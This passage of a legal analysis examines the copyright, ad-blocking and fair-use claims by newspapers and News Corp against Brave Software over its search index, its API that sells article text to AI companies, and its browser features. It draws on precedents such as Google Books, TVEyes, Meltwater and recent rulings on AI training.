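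In *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU* (2005), the Second Circuit considered WhenU's software, which could open a pop-up ad for a competitor when a user visited the contact lens seller's website. The trial judge had rejected the copyright theory that the pop-ups created an altered version of the site, but had issued an injunction under trademark law. The Second Circuit reversed the injunction, holding that WhenU hadn't "used" the seller's trademark in the legal sense. It noted that the ads appeared in a separate window and compared the practice to a drugstore placing its own brand next to a famous one.

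Brave's ads are less aggressive than WhenU's, judging by Schmetz's account. WhenU picked its ad based on the website a person was visiting, while Brave picks search ads by query and new-tab ads by country. The WhenU decision can't settle the newspapers' claim, because it concerned trademarks and their claim is under state law. It also didn't deal with removing a site's ads. Still, the newspapers will have difficulty persuading a New York judge that a separate window showing someone else's ad is inherently unfair to the site beneath it.

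### The reader's choice

Readers can lawfully ignore ads, just as television viewers have long left the room during commercials. Brave can argue that its browser only automates that choice for readers. In *Fox v. Dish* (2013), television networks objected to a recorder that automatically skipped commercials once the viewer turned the feature on. The Ninth Circuit observed that skipping commercials didn't involve Fox's copyright, because Fox owned the programs and not the commercials.

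Shields is on by default, so blocking ads in Brave is a less deliberate choice than the one Dish's customers made. A person who installed Brave for its privacy features may never have decided that the Tribune should lose its advertising. But Brave advertises the blocking prominently, and anyone can turn it off for a single site, so most users know about it. The larger problem is that the argument explains why readers do nothing wrong by blocking ads, while the newspapers' claim is about the money Brave makes afterwards, and a reader who blocks the Tribune's ads hasn't decided who should profit.

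Federal law may give Brave another defence based on the reader's choice. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, best known for protecting websites from liability for what users post, also protects companies that supply tools for filtering out "objectionable" material. The Ninth Circuit applied this protection in 2009 to a security program that blocked adware. In 2019 it held that the protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons, and the newspapers would describe Brave's conduct in roughly those terms because it both blocks and sells ads. Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law, but the newspapers have made that exception harder to use by insisting that the fifth count has nothing to do with copying.

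German courts have considered ad blocking more fully than American ones. Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo, the maker of the Adblock Plus extension. Eyeo lets through ads that meet its standards for being unobtrusive, and it charges large companies for this. An appeals court in Cologne had found the paid exceptions unlawful. In April 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that part of the ruling and held that Eyeo's business wasn't unfair competition. The court reasoned that users decide whether to block ads, and that a publisher can respond by shutting out visitors who do.

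Much of that reasoning would help Brave. American newspapers can also turn away visitors who block ads, but only if their sites can detect the blocking, which blocking tools often try to prevent. The comparison isn't exact, because Eyeo made its money by letting other companies' ads through, while Brave competes with publishers for advertisers.

Springer then argued under copyright law that a website's code is a computer program, and that Adblock Plus unlawfully modifies it by changing how the page loads in the reader's browser. Courts in Hamburg rejected this in 2022 and 2023. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly set aside the second ruling and sent the case back, because the Hamburg court hadn't established enough about the code and what the blocker does to it. The judges left open whether ad blocking infringes copyright.

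The newspapers suing Brave would gain little by adopting Springer's theory that blocking an ad modifies a protected work. Under that theory, the fifth count would concern the right to adapt the work, and *Briarpatch* would bar the count.

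## Brave's defence and its earlier lawsuit against News Corp

By 4 December 2026 the press had reported no public reply from Brave to the four newspapers, in court or outside it. Reports that give Brave's side use older material. Novaknown, for example, relies on Brave's lawsuit against News Corp and on a July 2023 statement in which Brave argued that other search engines treat web pages in much the same way. Brave made its fullest defence in the News Corp litigation, where it raised several arguments besides fair use. It may repeat them in New York, but it first made them in a dispute with another publisher, before it launched some of the products now at issue.

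### The letter and the first lawsuit

On 27 February 2025 News Corp's lawyers wrote to Brendan Eich, Brave's founder and chief executive. They accused Brave of copying News Corp articles into its index and selling the text to AI companies, in competition with News Corp's own licensing. They also called Brave's AI summaries "deliberately designed to siphon away traffic". They told Brave to stop and pay compensation, and asked which AI companies had received the text and on what terms. They gave Brave 14 days and mentioned that News Corp companies were already suing Perplexity.

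Brave didn't answer the letter. On 12 March, 13 days later, it sued News Corp and four of its subsidiaries in federal court in San Francisco. The case, No. 3:25-cv-02503, went to Judge Charles R. Breyer, as Law360's *Brave Software, Inc. v. News Corporation* (2025) records.

Brave asked for a declaratory judgment, which allows a company facing a real threat of a lawsuit to ask a court to settle the dispute without waiting to be sued. This lets the company choose the court and the timing. Reuters' *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival* (2025) described Brave's aim as forestalling a suit by News Corp. Brave wrote that News Corp owned thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of registered works and might seek billions of dollars. At the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 per work, 10,000 works would total $1.5 billion.

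Brave asked the court to declare that its copying was fair use, that News Corp was misusing its copyrights, and that Brave hadn't broken the terms of service on News Corp's websites. The court never ruled on these claims. In June 2025 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case without prejudice, which left Brave free to file again, and each side paid its own costs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case* (2025) noted that the case "had barely gotten anywhere".

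### Failed talks and a second lawsuit

News Corp says it agreed to the dismissal so that the companies could negotiate a licence, and that Brave withdrew after News Corp believed they had reached a deal. It describes the talks as lasting over a year in one place and nearly a year in another. Both could be right if the longer figure starts with the February 2025 letter and the shorter one with the June dismissal. News Corp gave no price or terms, so it's unclear how close the companies came. If its account is accurate, Brave was willing to discuss paying a publisher while maintaining that it owed nothing. This isn't much of an admission, because companies often negotiate over claims they think are wrong.

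Brave sued again on 19 May 2026, without notice, according to News Corp. This was a new case, No. 4:26-cv-04758, before Judge Jon S. Tigar in Oakland, although Stempel (2026), writing for Reuters, called it a "revised complaint". Brave asked for declarations on the same three subjects.

News Corp responded on 21 July with an answer and counterclaims. In an answer, a defendant admits or denies each allegation in the complaint, usually without giving reasons. News Corp simply denied much of what Brave had written about misuse and website terms. Its British and Australian companies separately asked the court to dismiss Brave's claims against them.

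Dow Jones and the publisher of the New York Post filed two counterclaims, one over copying articles into Brave's index to build products for business customers and the other over the text those products delivered. They asked for damages, an injunction, and a court order to destroy any index that contained their articles or that Brave couldn't show was free of them.

News Corp alleged that selling publishers' text to AI companies explained Brave's growth from an estimated $26 million in revenue in 2023 to an annual rate of about $100 million in 2025. It didn't break down that revenue, so its figures don't show how much came from the API, though the share may have been large. AdExchanger reported that most of Brave's revenue in early 2025 came from search ads.

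News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, used stronger language than his lawyers. Tani (2026), in *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*, quotes him accusing Brave of "illicitly fencing our journalists' work" and referring to "byte burglars". The four newspapers used the same images of fencing and burglary in their November complaints.

Brave and News Corp settled on undisclosed terms on 2 December 2026, a month after the newspapers sued. News Corp had written in July that it had "never refused to license" its articles, even to Brave, so the agreement may well include a licence. If it does, the newspapers will want to see it, because the price Brave paid one publisher would be evidence of what such articles are worth. Federal evidence rules restrict the use of settlements to prove that a disputed claim is valid, so even if the newspapers obtain the agreement,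 they might not be able to show it to a jury.

### Would the demands shut out small search engines?

In California, Brave focused mainly on competition. It pointed out that supposed alternatives to Google, such as DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, get their results from Microsoft's Bing, as the judge in Google's antitrust case found in August 2024. Brave argued that if indexing a website required the owner's permission, search engines might disappear, or at least only Google and Microsoft could afford to run one. It added that chatbot companies such as Mistral and Cohere compete with Google's Gemini and need search results from an independent supplier.

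The concern about suppliers has become more serious since then. Microsoft shut down its Bing search API for outside developers in August 2025. In a February 2026 post that News Corp quotes, Brave said that some of the ten leading language models relied on its index alone for their search-based answers.

Licences could also be expensive for a company of Brave's size. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to Novaknown, and Tani reports that Meta pays News Corp $50 million a year. Paying both publishers the same amounts would take 70% to 75% of Brave's reported revenue. Brave would presumably pay much less, since Amazon and Meta are far larger and may have bought broader rights, but it would also need licences from many other publishers.

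News Corp called Brave's "traditional search engine" argument a "strawman". It said it accepted search engines that show about 50 words and a link, but objected to Brave selling longer extracts to AI companies. On this view, Brave could lose its API business and still run a search engine.

News Corp's demands were broader than that reply suggests. According to Brave, News Corp told it in the February 2025 letter to stop accessing its websites, which would prevent Brave from indexing them. News Corp also objected in the letter to the AI summaries that ordinary users see. In its counterclaims, News Corp limited its infringement claims to the business products but still asked for the destruction of indexes containing its articles. Brave Search uses the same index as the API.

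However, Brave could have satisfied such an order by deleting News Corp's articles. By News Corp's account, Brave had already removed the company's websites from its results in March 2025, and later reported "exponential growth" in API use. A search engine can evidently survive without one group of newspapers, but Brave would have a much harder time if most publishers insisted on payment or removal.

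Brave also suggested that News Corp was suing a small rival of Google to help Google, which is News Corp's business partner. This argument was never very persuasive, since Rupert Murdoch spent years accusing Google of stealing his companies' articles. It would be even less persuasive against the four newspapers, which are all suing Microsoft, the owner of Bing, in the OpenAI litigation.

News Corp also questioned Brave's image as an independent builder. Brave told the court it had spent more than ten years developing its search technology, but News Corp pointed out that Brave bought a company called Tailcat in 2021 and used its technology. Both can be true, because Tailcat's developers had worked on search for years at Cliqz, a German company.

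Harm to competition isn't by itself a defence to copyright infringement. A court might consider it as part of fair use, or when choosing a remedy if Brave loses. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show that the injunction wouldn't harm the public interest. Brave could use its competition argument under that test to ask for an order that restricts the API but not the search engine.

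### Copyright misuse

Copyright misuse is a defence against an owner who uses a copyright to control something it doesn't cover. If a court finds misuse, it won't enforce the copyright until the owner stops, even against someone who copied the work. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company had made customers promise not to develop competing programs for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the company's copyright, although the defendants had copied its program.

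Brave accused News Corp of copyright misuse, saying it had demanded payment for fair use and for material that copyright doesn't protect. The fair use argument is circular. If Brave's copying is fair use, Brave wins without a misuse defence, and if it isn't, News Corp was entitled to ask for money.

Brave's complaint about unprotected material conflicts with its own quotation from the letter, in which News Corp demanded compensation for the use of its "copyrighted content". News Corp used the broader phrase "News Corp's content" when asking for information rather than payment.

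Brave has a slightly better argument about News Corp's website terms, which Brave says restrict the use of everything on the sites, including facts. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), the Seventh Circuit suggested that a software company might commit copyright misuse by using its licences to restrict access to public property data stored in its program. But that company was trying to control data that its customers had collected and others couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas anyone can read a Wall Street Journal article and repeat the facts in it.

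Copyright misuse looks like a weak defence in New York. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has recognized it since the 1990s, but the Second Circuit has apparently never squarely adopted it. Brave would also need evidence that the four newspapers had themselves misused their copyrights, and News Corp's letter can't show that. The Times's requests to Brave might show it if they went further than copyright allows, but the press hasn't published them.

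### Whether website terms bind a crawler

In its letter, News Corp also accused Brave of breaking the terms of service of News Corp's websites, which prohibit scraping (automatically extracting content). Brave answered that it had never agreed to those terms and that the Copyright Act preempts them in any case.

Some websites ask visitors to click a button to accept their terms (click-wrap). Others put the terms on a linked page and treat anyone who uses the site as having accepted them (browse-wrap). A crawler that only requests public pages presumably never clicks an "I agree" button, so News Corp would probably have had to rely on browse-wrap.

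Courts usually want evidence that the visitor knew about such terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit enforced a website's terms against a company that collected data from the site every day and admitted knowing the terms. Brave's claim that it never agreed is therefore harder to defend, at least for any visits it made after February 2025, when News Corp told it about the terms.

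Brave's preemption argument is stronger. In the Genius case over song lyrics, the Second Circuit found that federal law preempted the contract claim too, although Genius's terms prohibited commercial copying. A federal judge in San Francisco reached a similar result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which concerned scraping public posts from the social network X. News Corp denied Brave's arguments but brought no counterclaim for breach of contract, perhaps because of rulings like these.

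The four newspapers haven't brought a contract claim either, so Brave doesn't need to win this argument in New York. The newspapers' terms could still matter as evidence. If they prohibit scraping, Brave will find it harder to argue that the newspapers silently agreed to it.

Brave views the terms on its own API's output more favourably than websites' terms, although much of that output is other people's text. It can point out that API customers open an account and agree to its terms, whereas crawling a page involves no such agreement. But the Second Circuit's reasoning about Genius could also make it hard for Brave to enforce terms that restrict copying of publishers' text.

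### What Congress protected in 1998

Brave told the California court that Congress had recognized the value of search engines in the DMCA, which contains protections for online services as well as the ban on circumvention. Brave mentioned this only as background and didn't ask the court to rule that the DMCA protected it. News Corp didn't discuss the point in its July 2026 filing.

The DMCA's protections, known as safe harbours, are in section 512. One covers search engines that link to infringing pages. If a blogger posts a pirated copy of a Tribune article and Brave lists the blog in its results, the Tribune generally can't get damages from Brave for the link, provided that Brave:

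- didn't know that the copy was infringing;
- removes the link promptly once the Tribune complains;
- doesn't profit directly from infringement that it could control.

The newspapers, however, mainly object to Brave copying articles from their own websites, where the articles are legal, and delivering the text to others. Protection for a link doesn't cover those copies.

A second safe harbour covers caching, the temporary storage of pages so that users can get them more easily. In *Field v. Google*, the Nevada court held that this safe harbour protected the stored copies of web pages that Google offered alongside its search results. Brave could cite this decision, but it would have trouble meeting the conditions. The service has to pass on the material without changing its content, but LLM Context breaks pages into passages and returns a selection.

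If a website requires payment or a password, the law generally lets a caching service show the stored copy only to people who have met that requirement. Brave doesn't check whether an API customer subscribes to the Times, so the caching safe harbour seems an even worse fit for paid articles than for free ones. Neither safe harbour would help with the paywall blocker or the advertising claim, since section 512 limits liability only for copyright infringement.

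### How the two disputes differ

The newspapers make broader claims than News Corp did, and their examples involve more text.

| | News Corp case | The four newspapers' suits |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued first | Brave, twice | The newspapers |
| Claims against Brave | Direct copyright infringement | Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement, circumvention, unjust enrichment |
| Brave products | Extra snippets and AI summaries sold to businesses | Search index, Search API, Ask Brave, browser |
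| Text in the examples | About 120 to 215 words from each of three articles, and one entire article | 1,291 of 1,295 words from one article, over 1,200 from another |
| Brave's response to objections | Removed News Corp's sites from its results, according to News Corp | Ignored repeated requests, according to the Times |

Brave's argument in California that it provides only short extracts would be harder to use against the newspapers' examples.

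Brave may, however, have one advantage in New York. News Corp could say that it accepted ordinary search and objected only to the resale of text. According to Rijo, the newspapers' direct infringement count also covers the search index, so Brave can more easily call their suits an attack on search itself. The newspapers could avoid this problem by making clear, as News Corp did, that they object to how Brave uses the index, not to its existence.

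The News Corp case is almost no guide to how Brave will defend its paywall blocker or its advertising. News Corp's counterclaims didn't cover the browser, and the company mentioned Brave's abandoned plan to replace publishers' ads only as background.

### What the California case means for New York

Even if Judge Tigar had ruled on fair use, the New York court could have disagreed with him. A federal trial judge's decision doesn't bind other trial judges, and New York's federal courts follow the Second Circuit while California's follow the Ninth. A careful ruling on Brave's API would still have been influential, particularly if he had explained how the company's products work.

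A loss in California could have hurt Brave more directly. Courts can stop a company from rearguing an issue it has fully litigated and lost, even against an opponent who wasn't in the first case, so the newspapers could have tried to use a ruling against Brave. Brave couldn't have used a win against them in the same way, because they hadn't had a chance to argue their side. Differences between the products would have limited how far a ruling carried over, but the newspapers' suits still made the California case riskier for Brave. This may be one reason it settled a month later.

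The case ended by agreement, so it decided nothing that either side can rely on in New York. But the newspapers can generally still offer as evidence what Brave told the California court about its own products. Even if the products have changed since, Brave can't easily disown its description of how they worked then.

Brave could ask the New York court to transfer the suits to the Northern District of California, since federal law allows transfers for the convenience of the parties and witnesses. Brave is headquartered in San Francisco, and many of the engineers and documents may be there. In its answer to Brave's earlier lawsuit, News Corp conceded that Brave manages the disputed technology in that district. Brave might also stress that the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel aren't based in New York.

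A transfer still seems unlikely. The Times and the Daily News sued in their home city, and the Second Circuit requires a strong showing from a defendant who wants to move a case. In August 2025, a judge in the same New York court refused a request from Perplexity, which, like Brave, is based in San Francisco, to move a suit by Dow Jones and the New York Post to California. The court also has experience with the subject, since it handles the combined copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft.

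After the December settlement, Brave could no longer argue that one judge should handle all the disputes over its index, or that the New York court should wait for a ruling from Judge Tigar. Brave could still ask the court to pause the circumvention count until the Second Circuit decides the Yout case on YouTube downloads, but the newspapers could reasonably answer that the other four counts don't depend on that case.

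## Whether selling search results to AI companies is fair use

Brave asked the California court to declare its copying fair use, and settled with News Corp before any judge answered. In New York it would have to start again, and it would have the burden of proof, because fair use is a defence. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
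2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part is;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors, and one use of a work can be fair even if another is not. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher for $10,000 to use in an issue about Prince. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. The Court held that the purpose of the foundation's licence weighed against fair use, and said it was not judging other uses of the portrait, such as hanging it in a museum.

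A judge who follows *Warhol* would therefore consider separately three things Brave does with a Chicago Tribune article: copying it into the index, showing a snippet to someone using Brave Search, and selling long passages to an AI company. Brave (2025) resisted this division in its first complaint against News Corp, writing that a chatbot's use of its search engine is "legally no different" from a person's. News Corp's whole case depended on the difference between the two.

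### What each copy is for

Judges call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character and doesn't merely replace the original. Copying whole works to make them searchable has passed this test twice in the Second Circuit. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of university libraries scanned millions of books and let the public search them, but the results gave only page numbers. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google scanned more than 20 million books and also displayed short extracts. A search across millions of books tells people which ones discuss a subject, which no single book does.

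Brave's argument for its index follows these cases closely. Brave said its use was transformative because it runs a search engine and none of the News Corp companies does. News Corp accepted ordinary search but said Brave also copied its articles for a different purpose, to supply a product for AI companies.

The Second Circuit approved Google's extracts because they let people judge whether a book was relevant. Brave makes the same argument for the single snippet that a person sees under each search result. News Corp itself called that kind of search engine "a properly balanced tool of discovery". Press reports don't say whether the four newspapers would concede that such snippets are fair use, but they would have trouble persuading a New York judge that they aren't.

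Selling long passages is harder to defend. Brave argued that its API lets chatbots search the whole web when a user asks a question, which publishers can't offer. News Corp answered that Brave "does not enhance, analyze or reimagine" the articles and acts as an "unlicensed middleman" between publishers and AI companies.

The nearest precedent is *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the recordings searchable by the words spoken. Clients paid $500 a month and could watch as many clips as they liked, each up to ten minutes long. On appeal, Fox challenged only the clips, not the search function. The Second Circuit found the clip service somewhat transformative, because it let clients find the few minutes they wanted in an enormous amount of programming. But it held that the service wasn't fair use, since TVEyes gave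 clients nearly all the Fox content they wanted and paid Fox nothing.

This means News Corp went too far in claiming that Brave adds nothing, because picking the relevant paragraphs out of billions of pages is useful in much the way TVEyes was. It also means this usefulness probably won't be enough for a fair use defense. TVEyes could have told its clients when and where a report had aired without playing it to them, and Brave could give a chatbot company the link to a Tribune article without the text.

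In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a trial judge in the New York court rejected a similar defence from a company that monitored news websites for paying clients. Meltwater called itself a search engine, but the judge thought it was closer to a clipping service that clients used instead of reading the articles, and noted that they clicked through to them only about 0.08% of the time.

Brave could argue, as neither company could, that its API delivers a reporter's expression only so that a program can extract the facts, which copyright doesn't protect. For example, a chatbot answering a question about Chicago's budget uses the article's wording only to obtain the aldermen's votes.

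I expect this argument to carry some weight for a chatbot company that reads a passage and reports the facts in its own words. For Brave, two older Second Circuit decisions weigh against it. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the court held that photocopying journal articles wasn't fair use, even though Texaco's scientists copied them for their facts and ideas. In *Infinity Broadcast v. Kirkwood* (1998), a company let subscribers listen by telephone to radio stations in distant cities so they could check that advertisements had run or scout for talent, rather than for entertainment. The court looked at what the company itself did, which was to retransmit the broadcasts unchanged. Brave likewise delivers the Tribune's sentences unchanged, whatever its customers do with them.

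### News as factual writing

Brave called News Corp's articles "heavily factual", and copyright generally protects factual writing less than fiction. News Corp responded with several pages on the craft of journalism, including the work of writing a story's opening, or "lede", where a reporter decides how much certainty to attach to each fact.

The Second Circuit said in the Google Books case, which Google won, that the factual nature of news doesn't entitle others to copy and redistribute news reports freely. It repeated the point in *TVEyes*. The court also rarely lets the nature of the work decide a case. This factor may help Brave a little with snippets that consist mostly of a date or a vote count. It helps less with a long passage, which also contains the reporter's wording and choice of detail, and less still with a review from the Times's Wirecutter, much of which is judgment.

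The nature of a work can matter a great deal in a fair use case. In April 2026 the Third Circuit agreed that an online research platform was likely to win its fair use defence over copyrighted building standards, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026). Unlike Tribune articles, those standards had become part of building codes, and people need to be able to read the rules that bind them.

### How much Brave takes, and how much it passes on

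A search engine has to copy a whole article to index all its words. The Second Circuit accepted this for books, so copying whole articles shouldn't by itself count against Brave's index. Brave said it used no more of the articles than it needed to maintain its search engine.

The Google Books ruling gives more weight to how much text the service makes available to others. Google had taken elaborate precautions to limit this. Each snippet was about an eighth of a page, a search showed at most three from a book, and repeating the search produced the same three. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines may be all a reader wants.

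The table compares what users could get from the services in the main cases.

| Service | What a user could get | Did users pay? | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust search (2014) | Page numbers only | No | Yes |
| Google Books (2015) | Scattered snippets, at most 16% of a book after a lot of work | No | Yes |
| Meltwater (2013) | Headline, up to 300 characters of the opening, and about 140 around the search term | Yes | No |
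| TVEyes (2018) | Unlimited clips of up to ten minutes | Yes | No |
| Internet Archive (2024) | Whole books, on loan | No | No |

Brave's snippet for human searchers has the same 300-character limit as Meltwater's extract from the opening of an article, so length alone can't explain why Google won and Meltwater lost. An extract of the same length is a bigger share of a shorter article, and Meltwater took between 4.5% and 61% of each article in that case. It also regularly took the lede, which the judge considered the most valuable part. Brave picks the text that best matches the query, so it will sometimes take the lede and sometimes a later paragraph.

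The five extra snippets that Brave sells for AI use total 1,500 characters per page, more than three times what Meltwater delivered. After *Meltwater*, Brave's claim that snippets are a tiny share of the average web page is a risky argument for news stories, and it doesn't fit LLM Context at all. Google's precautions made it impractical to read a book through its search engine, but the Times says it got 1,291 of an article's 1,295 words from Brave.

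Brave could argue that most requests return only a few paragraphs from each newspaper. But TVEyes could have said that its clients usually watched short clips, and the Second Circuit was still troubled that ten-minute clips were long enough for most news segments. Limits like Google's, such as a cap on the share of any one article that Brave returns, would help Brave benefit from the Google Books ruling.

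### Which lost readers count

The effect on the market usually matters most in practice. Courts consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so Brave can't rely on being small.

A newspaper loses no money from having an article indexed if nobody sees the text. Brave argued that its snippets benefit publishers by sending them visitors who may subscribe or see advertising. Some searchers will find what they wanted in the snippet and not visit the site. The Second Circuit considered this kind of loss in the Google Books case, using the example of a student who learns from a snippet what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The biography's author may lose a sale, but the loss generally doesn't count against fair use because copyright gives the author no control over that fact.

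The Roosevelt example could be important for Ask Brave. If someone asks who won the vote on Chicago's budget and Ask Brave answers in one original sentence, the Tribune may lose a reader without having a copyright claim. The example doesn't help Ask Brave if it reproduces 1,200 words of the Tribune's report. Summaries can fall between these two cases. In November 2025 a judge in the New York court let publishers pursue a claim that AI summaries by Cohere, one of Brave's alleged customers, followed their articles too closely even when the wording was different. She didn't rule on fair use.

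When the Times sued Perplexity in December 2025, it claimed losses in "subscription, advertising, licensing, and affiliate revenue", according to LegalReader. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025) reported that the Times accused Perplexity of "large-scale, unlawful copying and distribution". Bot Mutiny summarizes a report that an unsealed Times filing quotes a document from Microsoft, an opposing party, describing a "doom loop" for the web and the companies that supply its content. The Times's lawyers chose that quotation, and it concerns Microsoft's products, not Brave's, but it is relevant to what would happen if every search company sold text in this way.

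Brave may ask for figures showing that newspapers lost readers because of its API. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit didn't require publishers to provide such figures. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, had scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies, one at a time for each printed copy it or a partner library owned. It offered statistics that it said showed no harm to sales, but they didn't persuade the court, which thought it obvious that free digital copies of whole books would compete with the publishers' own ebooks. The court left the burden of disproving harm on the Archive, even though it considered the lending noncommercial. Brave is in a weaker position because it sells its service, though it is helped by the fact that most API responses presumably don't contain whole articles.

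### The licences AI companies already buy

The newspapers' other claimed loss is licence fees, and they can cite actual licensing deals. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to pay for Times content, reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year, or a little under 1% of the Times's annual revenue. The deal lets Amazon train models on the articles and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa assistant. In 2024 OpenAI signed a five-year deal with News Corp that could be worth more than $250 million, including credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to News Corp's own Wall Street Journal. Meta reportedly pays News Corp $50 million a year, about the same annual amount as the OpenAI deal.

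News Corp listed other buyers in its counterclaims but did not give prices. OpenAI has agreements with Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times, Meta has one with Reuters, and Google has one with the Associated Press.

The Times claims a little over 10 million registered works. At Brave's list price of half a cent per request, 10 million requests would cost $50,000, assuming each returns one article. Nobody could buy the Times's whole archive this way, but an AI company that can get the text it needs for a fraction of a cent per request has less reason to pay the Times millions.

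Brave argued that the two markets are separate because publishers license articles for training, while Brave sells search. The Amazon agreement weakens this argument because it also covers excerpts and summaries shown to users. Brave is right that no newspaper can sell a search of the entire web, but Fox couldn't sell a search of 1,400 channels either. The Second Circuit considered it enough that TVEyes's clients paid for access to Fox's content and Fox received none of the money.

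The deals are imperfect evidence of what retrieval is worth. Each covers several rights, and an AI company may pay partly to avoid a lawsuit. If courts had already held that no licence was needed, the prices might be much lower.

### Is counting lost licence fees circular?

An old objection to counting lost licence fees as harm is that courts seem to assume the answer to the question they are deciding. A copyright owner can lose a fee only if the user needed a licence, and the user needed one only if the use wasn't fair. Taken far enough, counting lost fees would abolish fair use, because a publisher could offer to license quotations to book reviewers and then treat every unpaid quotation as a lost sale.

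The Second Circuit faced this problem in the Texaco case, where publishers had set up a clearinghouse that sold permission to photocopy. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in dissent that such a market would develop only if courts first rejected fair use. The majority accepted that courts can't count every fee a copyright owner might want to charge. It limited the inquiry to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and decided that photocopying licences had become such a market.

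Later decisions added a second limit. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court held that the posters' owner couldn't claim lost fees for a transformative use, even though the publisher had tried to buy a licence. In *HathiTrust*, the court similarly rejected authors' claims for lost fees from full-text search, saying that lost licensing revenue counts only when the use substitutes for the original.

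This gives the judge something other than the fee to consider, but some circularity remains, because the judge must still decide whether a use substitutes for the original before deciding whether the fee counts. Newspapers probably can't count lost fees for Brave's index and ordinary snippets, but they probably can for long passages. Jacobs, who had dissented in the Texaco case, wrote the *TVEyes* opinion and counted Fox's lost licensing revenue there, which may not help Brave.

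News Corp overstated the point when it wrote that the existence of a licensing market "defeats any contention" that unlicensed use does no harm. By that reasoning, the owner of the concert posters would have won. To show harm, the newspapers need both the licensing market and evidence that the unlicensed use substitutes for their work.

### What courts have said about AI

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use and highly transformative. He also held that fair use covered scanning printed books Anthropic had bought, but not building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

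In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered little evidence of harm. He thought other authors could often win by showing that a model trained on their books would flood the market with competing ones, a harm known as market dilution. Alsup had rejected that theory. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, partly because the argument is circular.

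Brave can rely on these decisions less than its customers can, because the purpose of the Search API is to deliver text, and neither case involved a product that delivered the authors' text to anyone. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, and in *Kadrey* the plaintiffs' own expert couldn't get Meta's model to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. The US Copyright Office drew much the same distinction in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the product summarizes or abridges the retrieved articles than when it provides links.

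The Third Circuit's September 2026 decision on the legal search company ROSS Intelligence was the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS wanted to build a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. It trained the tool on about 25,000 memos, written by a contractor, that paired legal questions with passages. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters sells through its Westlaw service. In February 2025, the trial judge found that ROSS had copied thousands of headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, according to the law firm FKKS.

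The appeals court agreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

She also noted that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, since it returned existing passages and created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the ruling's reach in other AI cases almost immediately. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues for a wide effect in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Authors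 Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

The distinction between writing new text and returning existing text may help OpenAI, but it does little for Brave's Search API, which, like ROSS's tool, only returns existing passages. Brave's position is worse than ROSS's in one respect, because Brave's customers receive the newspapers' own text, while ROSS's customers saw only public court opinions and never the headnotes. Brave's better reply is that it doesn't publish news and isn't trying to become a newspaper. The newspapers would have to argue, as News Corp did, that Brave competes with them in selling articles to AI companies. The distinction could help Ask Brave more, since it does write new text.

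None of these AI rulings binds the New York court, and they conflict on licence fees. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but the two California judges declined to.

### The motions in the OpenAI case

The New York court may rule first in the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. That litigation reached the summary judgment stage on 4 September 2026, when a judge can decide claims without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. Microsoft asked for a ruling that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news is fair use, as Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reported.

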